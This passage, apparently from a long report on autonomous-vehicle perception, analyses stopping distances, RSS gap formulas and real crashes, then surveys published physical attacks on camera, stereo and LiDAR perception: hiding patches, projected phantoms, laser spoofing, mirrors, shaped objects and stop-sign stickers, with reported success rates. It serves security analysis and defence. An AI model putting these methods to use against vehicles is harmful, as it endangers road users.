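| Traffic sign | A sign that applies to the car's road and lane | Meaning, including any number | About 39 metres before a stop line, or before passing a speed limit sign | Obey the sign |
| Traffic light | The light for the car's lane, even if it is dark | Colour, arrow and the lane it controls | From about 39 metres until the car reaches the line | Stop or proceed |
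| Lane lines | The lines currently in force on both sides | Position, curve and type | Continuously | Steer between them |

These distances are minimums. Rain and downhill slopes lengthen the braking distance, and a car whose software needs several frames to confirm an object must start detecting it earlier.

### What each kind of error costs

Perception can fail a duty by missing an object, detecting one that isn't there, or getting a real object's class or another property wrong.

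| Object | Miss | False detection | Wrong class or property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Collision | Needless braking or swerving | The car takes a crate for an empty bag and drives into it |
| Pedestrian | The car hits a person | Needless braking, or a car that will not move | The car takes a person for a post and predicts no movement |
| Traffic sign | The car drives through a stop sign | A stop in moving traffic | The car takes a 30 km/h limit for 80 |
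| Traffic light | The car enters the junction on red | The car obeys a light that does not exist | The car takes red for green |
| Lane lines | The car loses track of its lane | The car steers along a crack or shadow | The car takes a solid line for a broken one and crosses it |

If a car obeys a false limit of 80 km/h on a 30 km/h street, it needs 52 metres to stop instead of 10. Every duty about obstacles and pedestrians on that street then becomes harder to meet, even though the car still detects the road.

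Misclassification can also prevent a car from avoiding a person its sensors have detected. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres away. On the assumptions used here, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from its speed. But the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

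Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. At that speed, a car travels nearly 20 metres in one second. Uber relied on the human safety operator to step in, but she was not watching the road.

Concern about false alarms is reasonable, because braking for nothing can injure people. Suppose a car at 100 km/h brakes at 6 m/s² for a pedestrian who does not exist, and a human driver is following 28 metres, or one second, behind. If that driver takes 1.6 seconds to respond and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a closing speed of about 35 km/h. The driver would have needed a gap of 44 metres to avoid the collision. He was following too closely, but many people do, and a careful driver in front would not have braked.

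Engineers have to balance the two errors when they set the confidence at which the car reacts to a detection. Let p be the probability that a reported object is real, M the harm from failing to brake for a real one and F the harm from braking for nothing. Braking causes less expected harm when

pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds about 0.1 per cent. On an empty road, a false alarm does almost no harm, so the threshold can be lower still. With a lorry close behind, a false alarm is much more harmful, so the threshold should be higher.

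Such a low threshold for braking causes more false alarms. A detector that processes ten frames per second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so if it reports a false object in one frame out of 10,000, it does so three or four times an hour on average. Cars avoid most of the resulting emergency stops by checking whether an object persists over several frames, but if the object is detected late, there may not be time for this check. A low threshold also makes it easier for an attacker to stop the car with a fake pedestrian.

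The UN rules deal with both errors, though not equally clearly. They forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, which would cover a car that keeps braking for obstacles that aren't there. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain proposed guidance clarifying that ordinary manoeuvres, such as joining from a slip road or waiting to turn, don't break this rule merely because other drivers must adjust their speed. SAE proposed that manufacturers analyse the root cause of every collision during approval testing and, if the ADS contributed, show that they have fixed the causes. That would be a sensible way to handle phantom braking, because the following driver may be legally at fault for the collision, and a count of at-fault crashes would then leave out the false detection's contribution.

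### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car must also keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) quotes an early version of the European rules that required "sufficient space" to avoid a collision, and the final text refers to "appropriate distances", but neither phrase includes a number.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driving technology, had supplied a formula in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns common-sense driving rules into mathematics. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

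d = vᵣρ + ½αρ² + (vᵣ + αρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The response time of the rear car is ρ, and α is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car never brakes harder than B.

The formula describes a worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is speeding up. The term vᵣρ is the distance the rear car would cover during its response time at its original speed, and ½αρ² is the extra distance from accelerating. The next term is the rear car's braking distance from the higher speed it has reached. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car also moves forward before it stops.

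With both cars at 100 km/h, a response time of 0.5 seconds, α = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe gap is

13.9 + 0.25 + 69.0 − 48.2 ≈ 35 metres

If the car in front is stationary, the last term is zero and the gap grows to 83 metres, which is the ordinary stopping distance plus an allowance for the acceleration.

A rear car will not run into the front car if it starts with a safe gap and brakes as the model prescribes whenever the gap falls to the minimum. This is proved mathematically, without crash statistics, but the proof depends on the chosen limits. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap in the example is 45 metres instead of 35. Choosing every limit cautiously would make the gaps so long that other drivers would keep moving into them.

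More importantly for attacks, the proof uses the real positions and speeds of the cars, while the software only has estimates. Suppose the real gap is 30 metres but the software measures 40. It compares 40 with the required 35 and does nothing, although the car is already too close. If the front car is travelling at 80 km/h and the software estimates 100, the software still calculates a required gap of 35 metres, but the car really needs 52. If the detector misses the front car, the software has no gap to calculate. The proof remains valid in all these cases, but it no longer guarantees that the car on the road is safe.

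Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguished a "safety-critical miss", in which the software treats a dangerous situation as safe, from a "safety-critical ghost", in which it treats a safe situation as dangerous. Neither term covers errors that do not change the car's response, such as a slightly wrong outline for a parked car on the far side of the road. Counting these safety-critical errors is a better measure of perception than the share of all objects detected, because it reflects how errors affect driving.

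Some evidence suggests that the gap to the vehicle ahead is a useful warning sign. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study that used recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the gap scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) scored 0.832. Monitoring of this kind still relies on detecting the vehicle ahead.

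### Cases in which correct perception is hard to define

RSS assumes correct perception. What counts as correct is clear for a car 30 metres ahead, but for signs, lights and road markings it depends on conventions that the pixels alone may not determine.

If an advertisement contains a life-size photograph of a stop sign, a detector can correctly recognise the sign, but the car should drive on because the sign has no authority over the road. The car could ignore any sign missing from its map, but it would then also ignore new signs and temporary signs at roadworks, which Principle 1 of the British draft specifically includes. Requiring a signpost doesn't work either, since a crossing guard may hold a stop sign by hand. The software has to use a sign's position, surroundings and movement to determine whether it applies, which gives an attacker more to imitate than the red octagon.

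A traffic light that has lost power still affects what a driver must do. The Highway Code tells drivers to treat the junction as unmarked and proceed with great care, and California law requires them to stop as they would at an all-way stop. A component that reports only red, amber, green or "no light" cannot distinguish a junction whose traffic light has lost power from one that never had a light. It needs a separate output for a light that is present but dark, and either a map or a clear view of the housing to produce it.

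Waymo faced this problem in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Some cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what they had detected. This caution was reasonable at a single junction, but a surge of requests from across the fleet left cars waiting and added to the congestion.

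An American school bus involves almost all of these duties at once. It is a large obstacle, its flashing red lights are a signal, its folding stop arm carries a sign, and children may walk out from in front of it. State laws require drivers to stop while the lights flash and the arm is out, with exceptions for some divided roads. British law has no equivalent rule. Principle 10 is about this sort of difference.

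In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car passing a stopped school bus while children were getting off. According to NHTSA, which opened an investigation the following month, the car stopped and then drove around the front of the bus. Waymo said the lights and stop arm were not visible from the driveway the car was leaving. That may excuse the component that reads signs, but it is a weaker excuse for the car as a whole, because a careful driver who saw children leaving a school bus would wait even if the arm was out of view.

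The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 incidents in which Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses since the start of the school year. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall covering about 3,000 cars. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had already installed by mid-November, so the cars did not have to return to a workshop. The Austin district recorded further violations after the update, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

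The Waymo incidents involved no known attacker. The buses were large, brightly coloured and fitted with equipment designed to attract attention, yet Waymo, which runs the largest driverless service, needed more than one attempt to make its cars stop for them reliably. This suggests that detecting an object is not enough to meet a duty to respond to it. A car can detect the bus perfectly and still fail because it misjudges whether the stop arm is extended or moves off too early.

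When road crews move a lane, they grind off or cover the old lines, but traces often remain, and in low sun or on a wet surface the traces can be brighter than the new paint. Both sets are real marks, so a car that detects lines accurately still has to work out which ones are in force. In Germany, yellow temporary lines override white ones, so the car has to tell the colours apart. Elsewhere it may have to rely on the paths of other vehicles, the kerb or a recent map, but a map made before the roadworks will show the old lanes.

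A car that follows the wrong lane line can cause a fatal crash. In March 2018, a Tesla using Level 2 lane centring steered out of its lane at a motorway exit in Mountain View, California. It entered the paved triangle between the diverging roads and hit a barrier, and the driver died. The NTSB attributed the steering to limitations of the system and found that the driver had not responded, probably because a game on his phone distracted him.

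A car without a driver needs some other response when it cannot tell which lane lines apply. The European Commission includes lane markings among the ODD conditions that an ADS must recognise, and requires the car to stop safely when it reaches the limits of its ODD. The car should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest place available. On a motorway with roadworks and no hard shoulder, that place may be a live lane, where the stationary car becomes an obstacle for traffic behind it.

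## Attacks on the detection of obstacles and pedestrians

A car travelling at 50 km/h must detect a pedestrian from at least 23 metres away to stop in time. An attacker who wants a collision must keep the pedestrian hidden in every sensor scan until the car is closer than that. To cause false braking, the attacker may need to make the car detect a nonexistent pedestrian for only a fraction of a second. Hiding attacks are therefore usually harder to carry out on a moving car, although their consequences are worse.

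### Prints and clothing that hide people from cameras

The best-known early patch for hiding people was designed for security cameras, not cars. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé created a printed pattern that a person could carry to avoid detection by YOLOv2. This detector gives each candidate rectangle an "objectness" score for how likely it is to contain any object. The pattern lowered this score, so the software discarded the rectangle around the person.

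"Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras: Adversarial Patches to Attack Person Detection" describes a patterned patch designed to hide people from the detector YOLOv2. When the patch was added digitally to photographs, YOLOv2 found only about 26 per cent of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise in the same place, it still found 87 per cent, so most of the effect came from the pattern and very little from covering part of the body. The paper also shows a printed copy working on video, but reports that the pattern did not transfer well to detectors with a very different design, such as Faster R-CNN.

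An adversarial pattern is harder to use on a shirt than on a stiff board, because fabric folds as its wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), measured how a shirt deforms on a walking person and included those deformations among the transformations over which they optimised the pattern. The pattern hid people from YOLOv2 in 74 per cent of frames in digital tests and in 57 per cent when someone wore the printed shirt in front of a camera. An earlier method that ignored folds had a success rate of only 18 per cent.

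A success rate of 57 per cent is impressive for a T-shirt but probably not enough to make a car hit its wearer. A car that processes ten frames per second would still detect the person about four times a second on average, and a tracker can estimate the person's position between detections. Distance also makes the attack harder, because the print has to work from more than 20 metres away, where it is small and blurred in the camera image.

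Later designs addressed some of these weaknesses. In 2022, Hu, Huang and colleagues covered whole garments with a repeating texture, so that a camera would record enough of the pattern from any side. Gupta and Passerone describe a patch by Wei and colleagues that hid pedestrians from visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time, because its outline was optimised for both. This matters at night, when an infrared camera may be the best backup for an ordinary one.

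Researchers have applied the same idea to vehicles. Gupta and Passerone report that a printed patch on a car's bonnet hid the car from the YOLOv3 detector indoors and outdoors. They also report that a camouflage pattern developed with a one-tenth scale model misled vehicle detectors in a driving simulator.

Vehicles and other obstacles seem a more realistic place for an adversarial patch than clothing, because a patch on a parked car endangers the people in the car behind it, while someone who walks into traffic in a shirt that hides them from cars mostly endangers themselves.

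### Projected phantoms

An attacker can make a car detect a pedestrian who is not there by projecting an ordinary image, without any optimised pattern. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Ben Nassi and colleagues projected an image of a person onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X that was using driver assistance. The car treated the image as a real person and slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour.

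The projected image differs from the T-shirt because it looks like a person. The detector classifies its appearance correctly, but the car wrongly treats a flat patch of light as a body it could hit. The test car also had radar, which would have received no echo from the projection. The researchers suspected that Tesla had chosen to make the car brake for something that only the camera detected rather than risk ignoring a person. If they were right, the radar did nothing to prevent this attack.

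The earlier *MobilBye* study (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) projected road signs in view of a Mobileye 630 PRO, a windscreen device that warns the driver but does not control the car. The device registered signs projected for only a tenth of a second. The researchers made 20 test drives in each hour of the day and succeeded most often in the evening and at night, because daylight washes out the projected image.

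A human remained in charge of both products, and the Tesla slowed by only four miles per hour, much less than in an emergency stop. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the car treated the phantom as real than that the phantom would have caused a crash. The same image could be more dangerous to a driverless car travelling faster with other vehicles close behind.

Printed images can have a similar effect without electricity. Gupta and Passerone describe AdvRoad, a method for generating posters that resemble the road surface. When someone lays one on the road, detectors that estimate three-dimensional positions from camera images detect an object that isn't there. Its developers have tested the method both on a computer and physically.

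Infrared cameras are also vulnerable, because heat can register as an obstacle. heise online's *Study* reports that University of Florida researchers used heat sources to create phantom obstacles for the thermal cameras that some automated vehicles use in darkness and fog. The researchers did not need to touch the cameras.

### Repeated patterns and stereo cameras

A car with two cameras side by side could reject a projected pedestrian by measuring distance and finding that the figure was flat. The software calculates an object's distance as

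Z = fB/d

where Z is the distance, f the focal length of the cameras in pixels, B the gap between them, and d the disparity, which is how many pixels the object shifts from one image to the other.

To find d, the software takes a small area of the left image and searches the right image for the best match. On regular stripes, several areas match about equally well. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

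C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

Here C is the mismatch between pixel x in the left image and the pixel d places to its left in the right image, s is the width of one repeat in pixels, and n is any whole number. A match that is off by one or more whole repeats therefore scores almost as well as the right one.

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and the car ahead is 15 metres away. The true disparity is 20 pixels. If a pattern on that car repeats every 10 pixels, disparities of 30 and 10 pixels also fit, giving distances of 10 and 30 metres. If the software calculates 10 metres, it may brake unnecessarily. If it calculates 30 metres, a car travelling at 50 km/h, which needs 23 metres to stop, would appear to have seven metres to spare when it was already eight metres too close to stop.

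According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, found that such patterns can trick several sensors, matching algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The automated car behind it calculated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was, with an error large enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team ran the tests in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled facility, and will present the work in November 2026.

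Rampazzi points out that a striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. The error is therefore a problem for ordinary safety testing too, and manufacturers have a reason to fix it even if they consider attacks unlikely.

The announcement gives no error sizes or success rates. Its description of the vulnerability as "previously overlooked" needs some qualification, because *DepthVanish* explained the ambiguity a year earlier and cited a still older attack that added repetitive noise to the whole image. The announcement also says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but in *DepthVanish*, simply repeating a pattern inside a patch had almost no effect, and the software estimated 7.1 metres for a patch 7 metres away. Both results can hold if placement and design matter a great deal, but they suggest that not every striped object will confuse a stereo system.

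Attackers can also use texture to hide an object from stereo cameras. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage that covers an object's whole surface and makes the object's estimated depth merge with that of the background. The researchers tested it in simulation and on real stereo recordings under different lighting, weather and viewpoints. In a complete driving system, it led to missed obstacles and faulty paths.

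### False points in a LiDAR scan

LiDAR measures distance by timing the echoes of its own light pulses, so it doesn't depend on what an object looks like, but it has to distinguish those echoes from other incoming light. If an attacker's pulse arrives 40 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a point six metres away, whether or not anything is there. Researchers call this spoofing.

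Early experiments showed that spoofing could produce false points, but did not show whether a car would treat them as an obstacle. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Cao and colleagues, tested this on Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo detected no obstacle when they replayed false points from an indoor laser experiment. A real car about seven metres ahead returned a much wider cluster, with many more points than their equipment could inject.

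Optimising the positions of the few points that the attackers could control then raised the success rate to around 75 per cent. In simulation, the false obstacle could make a moving car brake hard or keep a stationary one from setting off. The optimisation required knowledge of Apollo's detector, so this was a white-box attack.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), by Sun and colleagues, describes an attack that does not require knowing how the detector works. A car that is far away, or mostly hidden behind another, returns only a few LiDAR points. The detectors they studied had learned to accept such sparse clusters as cars, even directly in front of the vehicle with nothing in the way, where a real car would return far more points. By imitating a sparse cluster, the researchers could create a false car five to eight metres ahead, with an average success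 rate of around 80 per cent.

The spoofing measurements came from one model of LiDAR, and the effects on the car were simulated. The braking would still have been dangerous, because a car at 50 km/h cannot stop in eight metres and would brake as hard as it could.

Researchers also learned to remove real objects from the scan, either by moving an object's points somewhere harmless or by swamping the sensor with so many pulses that it lost the true echoes. Removal is the more threatening attack against a car without a driver. However, it has to succeed in many consecutive scans, and the laser must keep hitting a small sensor on the roof of a moving car.

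Nobody had shown that LiDAR spoofing was feasible on a road. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reviewed eight earlier physical studies in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Most used a stationary target. The fastest target moved at 5 km/h relative to the attacker, the longest range was 15 metres, and no study had attacked a vehicle that driving software was controlling.

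### The 2025 test at 60 km/h

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented experiments at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2025. They put a spoofing device beside a private test road, two metres from the lane. A pedestrian stood ten metres from the device, also two metres outside the lane. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards them at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The device located the sensor by the infrared light that every LiDAR emits and turned to follow it from about 110 metres away.

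The experiments tested several assumptions that had made spoofing look impractical.

| Earlier assumption | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker cannot keep a laser on a fast, distant car | Hide a pedestrian from a car approaching at 60 km/h | Hidden in 96 per cent of readings at 20 to 30 metres and in all of them from 30 to 70 metres |
| Newer LiDARs that check for their own pulses resist removal | Attack two such LiDARs in a static indoor set-up | A new method removed at least 96 per cent of the points in the targeted area, against about 20 per cent at most for the older method |
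| A spoofed LiDAR may not change what the car does | Attack a small vehicle driven by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system | The vehicle hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h, and in another test stopped for a wall that did not exist |

The pedestrian result is particularly worrying because the detector missed the pedestrian at around the distance a car needs to stop. A car at 60 km/h needs about 31 metres, assuming the same delay and firm braking as in the earlier calculation for 50 km/h. If the pedestrian had been in the lane and the car had detected them only at 20 metres, it would have hit them at about 42 km/h. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every reading between 10 and 40 metres, so the attack caused the misses in that range.

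The evidence that attacks work on newer LiDARs is weaker. To stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another, manufacturers made these sensors vary the gaps between their pulses so that each can recognise its own echoes. The researchers' new method overcame this by concentrating its pulses on the moments when the LiDAR was scanning the target. Outdoors, it hid a stationary car 12 metres away in 98 per cent of readings over 15 seconds.

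In the 60 km/h test, the new method had a reported success rate of 50 per cent at 20 to 30 metres. But the detector missed the pedestrian in 51 per cent of readings at that distance even without an attack, so the attack had no measurable effect there. Between 30 and 40 metres, the attack raised misses from 47 to 87 per cent. A high success rate is weak evidence that an attack works unless the detector performs well when it is not under attack.

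The false wall was possible only with an older LiDAR with a predictable scanning pattern. Newer sensors that randomise their timing block this kind of injection. Against the older model, the researchers placed an average of more than 1,000 false points between 20 and 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h.

No test combined high speed with automated driving. Sato and colleagues limited the collision test to 5 km/h to protect their facilities, and the false-wall test to 15 km/h because the road was too short to go faster. They argue that the results would very likely carry over to faster automated vehicles, since the laser worked at 60 km/h and the software had failed to brake at 5 km/h. Their argument is plausible but a little too confident, because a commercial robotaxi may have sensors and checks that their small vehicle lacked. They acknowledge that companies may have their own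 countermeasures, and informed developers of Level 3 and Level 4 cars before publication.

The paper also lists limits on the attack. The device could follow only one LiDAR, and it worked on a straight, flat road with the sensor at a known height. Its parts cost about $2,300, on top of more than $11,000 of laboratory equipment that, according to the paper, a skilled attacker could partly replace with cheaper devices. A determined group could afford this, though it is far more than a casual prank would justify.

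### Shaped objects, mirrors and tape

LiDAR detection can also fail when the sensor receives only genuine echoes of its own pulses. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes objects that attackers can place on a vehicle, with shapes and sizes chosen to reduce a detector's confidence that the vehicle is there. In 2020, Tu and colleagues reported that one such object on a car's roof could hide the whole car from LiDAR detectors with a success rate of 80 per cent, which they measured by adding the object to recorded point clouds.

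Adding an object to a car can make a LiDAR detector miss the car. The detector has learned what arrangement of points a car usually produces, and the extra points change that arrangement where the detector is sensitive to it. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues that Gupta and Passerone describe, LiDAR detectors made the opposite error and classified 3D-printed polyhedrons as vehicles.

A mirror can disrupt LiDAR without having an optimised shape. It deflects the pulse, so the sensor may receive nothing from the mirror itself, or may record a reflected object as if it stood behind the glass. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) used mirrors to attack LiDAR at low cost and without electronics. According to the summary in *MirrorDrift* (2026), the mirrors added false points and suppressed the returns from real objects.

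Reflective sheets on the ground can also produce a false obstacle. A real object blocks the laser and leaves a shadow behind it, an area of road with no points. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues imitated only the shadow, and detectors reported an object. They tested the attack at distances of 1 to 14 metres. A false obstacle that close leaves a car time only for hard braking. Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 50 km/h would require a longer range, because the car should start braking earlier.

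All these attacks depend on the car passing a particular object or place. An attacker who can touch the car may instead tamper with the sensor, so that the source of the error moves with the car. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented what they call a perspective-shift attack on both LiDAR and cameras. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) reports that the attacker places a specific kind of tape over the sensor. Laskov gives no measurements, so his account is evidence that the attack exists but not of how often a car would fail.

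Damage to a camera's lens can have a related effect. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied how scratches on the lens can change the distances that software estimates from the camera's images.

Laskov notes that these sensors can be reached from outside the car and that owners rarely check them for tape. The problem may be worse for privately owned cars, since a robotaxi operator can inspect its fleet every day. In a roadside attack, by contrast, the attacker never has to approach the car, and every passing vehicle with the same weakness is at risk.

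There is little sign that criminals currently do either. In a keynote abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity said that confirmed car security incidents remain largely limited to theft and engine tuning. He also expects AI to make attacks cheaper and easier, so past incidents may not be a good guide to future ones.

### One object that deceives camera and LiDAR

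An obvious defense against these attacks is to use several sensors, in the hope that an attacker can fool only one. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested this defense by searching for a shape that an attacker could give to an ordinary-looking object, such as a traffic cone, so that neither sensor's detector would report it.

A printed pattern mostly affects a camera, and a laser pulse mostly affects a LiDAR, but the shape of an object affects both. It determines the outline and shading that appear in the camera image, and also where each laser pulse lands and how far it travels. The attacker can therefore search for one shape S that makes the total

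C(S) + L(S)

as small as possible, where C is the camera detector's confidence that an object is present and L is the LiDAR detector's. The researchers simulated both sensors so that they could calculate how a small change in shape would alter each score. They limited how far the shape could depart from the original object and averaged over different positions of the approaching car, much as a patch designer averages over viewing angles.

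The shapes escaped detection more than 90 per cent of the time across several types of object. The researchers 3D-printed examples and recorded them with real cameras and LiDARs to check whether the effect also occurred in the physical world. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo collided with the object in every trial.

The attack was white-box, and no real car hit anything. The attack still refutes the assumption that an attacker needs a separate method for each sensor. An ordinary cone is soft, but an attacker could fill one with something heavy, so the car would need to avoid it.

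Some attacks on fusion target only one sensor. A rectangle around an object in a camera image indicates the object's direction but not its distance, so the object could be anywhere in a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region with its tip cut off that widens away from the camera. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton and colleagues placed false LiDAR points inside the frustum of a real vehicle but at the wrong distance. The camera image still showed a vehicle in that direction, so the false position looked consistent with it. The researchers tested three LiDAR-only models and five fusion models, and found all of them significantly vulnerable.

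An attacker can also deceive the camera so that it matches a false LiDAR reading. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a review of attacks on automated vehicles, includes a simulation that combines infrared light for the camera with spoofing for the LiDAR, so that a phantom appears in both sensors at once. The simulation is only a proof of concept, and nobody has shown that the two effects would stay aligned on a moving car.

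Extra sensors also seem to help. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks through the camera alone had limited effect on vehicles with several sensors, while LiDAR was critical to their safety. It assumed that malicious software had taken over a sensor, which gives an attacker more control than a sticker or projector would. Since even that attacker achieved little through the camera, many of the printed patches described earlier would probably achieve less against a car with a good LiDAR.

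According to *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), hiding an object from the LiDAR can lead to a collision if the LiDAR dominates the fused estimate and the attack continues without long gaps at close range. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues go further, calling sensor fusion far from sufficient as a defence. The collision in their test doesn't establish this, because they say the vehicle detected obstacles with LiDAR only.

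### What several sensors are worth if they fail together

The case for several sensors often rests on a multiplication. Suppose a camera misses one pedestrian in 100 and a LiDAR also misses one in 100. If the two fail independently, the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01 per cent. Adding the second sensor has made a complete miss 100 times rarer.

Independence means that a miss by the camera does not make a miss by the LiDAR any more likely. Without it, the correct calculation is

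P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(LiDAR misses, given that the camera has missed)

If whatever defeats the camera always defeats the LiDAR too, the second factor is 1 and the result is 1 per cent, so the LiDAR adds nothing.

Real sensors fall between these extremes, and even a small shared cause has a large effect. Suppose each sensor still misses 1 per cent of pedestrians, but one-tenth of those misses come from something that affects both, such as very heavy rain. The shared cause alone makes both sensors miss 0.1 per cent of pedestrians. The remaining misses coincide by chance for about another 0.008 per cent, so the total is roughly 0.11 per cent. That is about 11 times the rate expected if the sensors failed independently, although separate tests of the camera and the LiDAR would still show that each misses 1 per cent.

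An attacker can make a shared cause of failure as common as they like in one place. If someone leaves an object in the road and its shape escapes both detectors 90 per cent of the time, the relevant miss rate for cars on that road is about 90 per cent, even though the detectors rarely fail together elsewhere.

The multiplication also assumes that the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian. If each sensor independently raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of situations, the car will brake needlessly in about 2 per cent of them. Engineers could instead require both sensors to agree, which would cut false alarms to 0.01 per cent. But the car would then miss a pedestrian whenever either sensor did, or about 2 per cent of the time.

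The rule determines which attack is easy. Under the "either" rule, a projector that fools the camera is enough to make the car brake, as the Tesla test seems to illustrate. Under the "both" rule, a laser that removes a pedestrian from the LiDAR data is enough to make the car drive on, even if the camera image is perfect. Most real systems weigh the evidence instead of following a simple rule, but they still have to decide what to do when one sensor detects a person and another does not.

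Engineers therefore have to measure whether the sensors fail independently, by recording how often they miss the same pedestrian at the same moment. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that this happens in fewer than 0.01 per cent of cases would take about 30,000 encounters with no joint misses. A large fleet could collect that many, but the result would not cover attacks unless some of the encounters included deliberately deceptive objects.

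## Attacks on traffic signs and on models that obey written words

LiDAR and radar can help a car find a pedestrian whom its camera has missed, but they are little help in reading signs. A LiDAR can detect the board, but a 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign have the same shape, so the car normally relies on a camera to tell them apart. A map can supply a road's usual limit, but not one on a sign that workers put up this morning. Someone who wants a car to disobey a sign therefore mainly has to fool its cameras.

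Software can read signs in one stage or two. In a two-stage system, a detector finds the signs in the full camera image, and a classifier reads each one from a cropped picture. A single-stage system does both at once. Classification is the easier task because the sign is already centered and fills most of the cropped picture. Much of the early disagreement about altered signs arose because some researchers tested only a classifier, while others wanted to know what a whole car would do.

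### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued against worrying in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), because their altered signs failed from most distances and angles. They thought each pattern depended on the scale at which the camera viewed it, so a car might misread a sign briefly and then read it correctly a few metres further on. They left open whether anyone could design a pattern that worked from most positions. If nobody could, they thought adversarial examples might have little practical importance.

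Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues released an answer the same month. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) credits them with the first study of how robust sign classifiers are. They modelled how a sign's appearance varies in practice and looked for black and white stickers that would fool a classifier across all of those variations. In their 2018 published version, stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier label it a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car.

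Lu's group was not convinced, and in October 2017 they reported that two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still found the stop signs that the other team had altered. They pointed out that the other team had cropped the sign out of each frame and resized it before the classifier received it. This makes a distant sign as large as a near one, which removes most of the problem of scale. A detector must instead draw its own rectangle around the sign, and because the rectangle is imprecise, the pattern keeps shifting within it.

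Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, by the same sceptics (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), described patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including on physical objects. The patterns needed large, visible changes, and the researchers called their existence surprising for the same reasons they had earlier doubted it.

In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues also tested object detectors. Outdoors, YOLOv2 missed a stop sign covered with an adversarial poster in 72.5 per cent of video frames, and one with adversarial stickers in 63.5 per cent. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN in 40.2 per cent of outdoor frames, although they had not designed it for that detector.

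Lu's group was right about the attacks that existed in mid-2017, and right that an attack that fools a classifier may not fool a detector. But the title of their first paper claimed too much, because it offered general reassurance based on the failure of one generation of methods, and that reassurance lasted only about five months. Their point about distance is still the best test of a new attack. A detector that misses a sign in 63.5 per cent of frames still finds it in more than a third, and whether the car stops depends largely on whether those frames come early enough.

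### Patches around the edge of a sign

A driver or road worker may notice a sticker in the middle of a sign. Ji and colleagues instead confined their pattern to a thin ring around the sign's edge, leaving the number or symbol uncovered.

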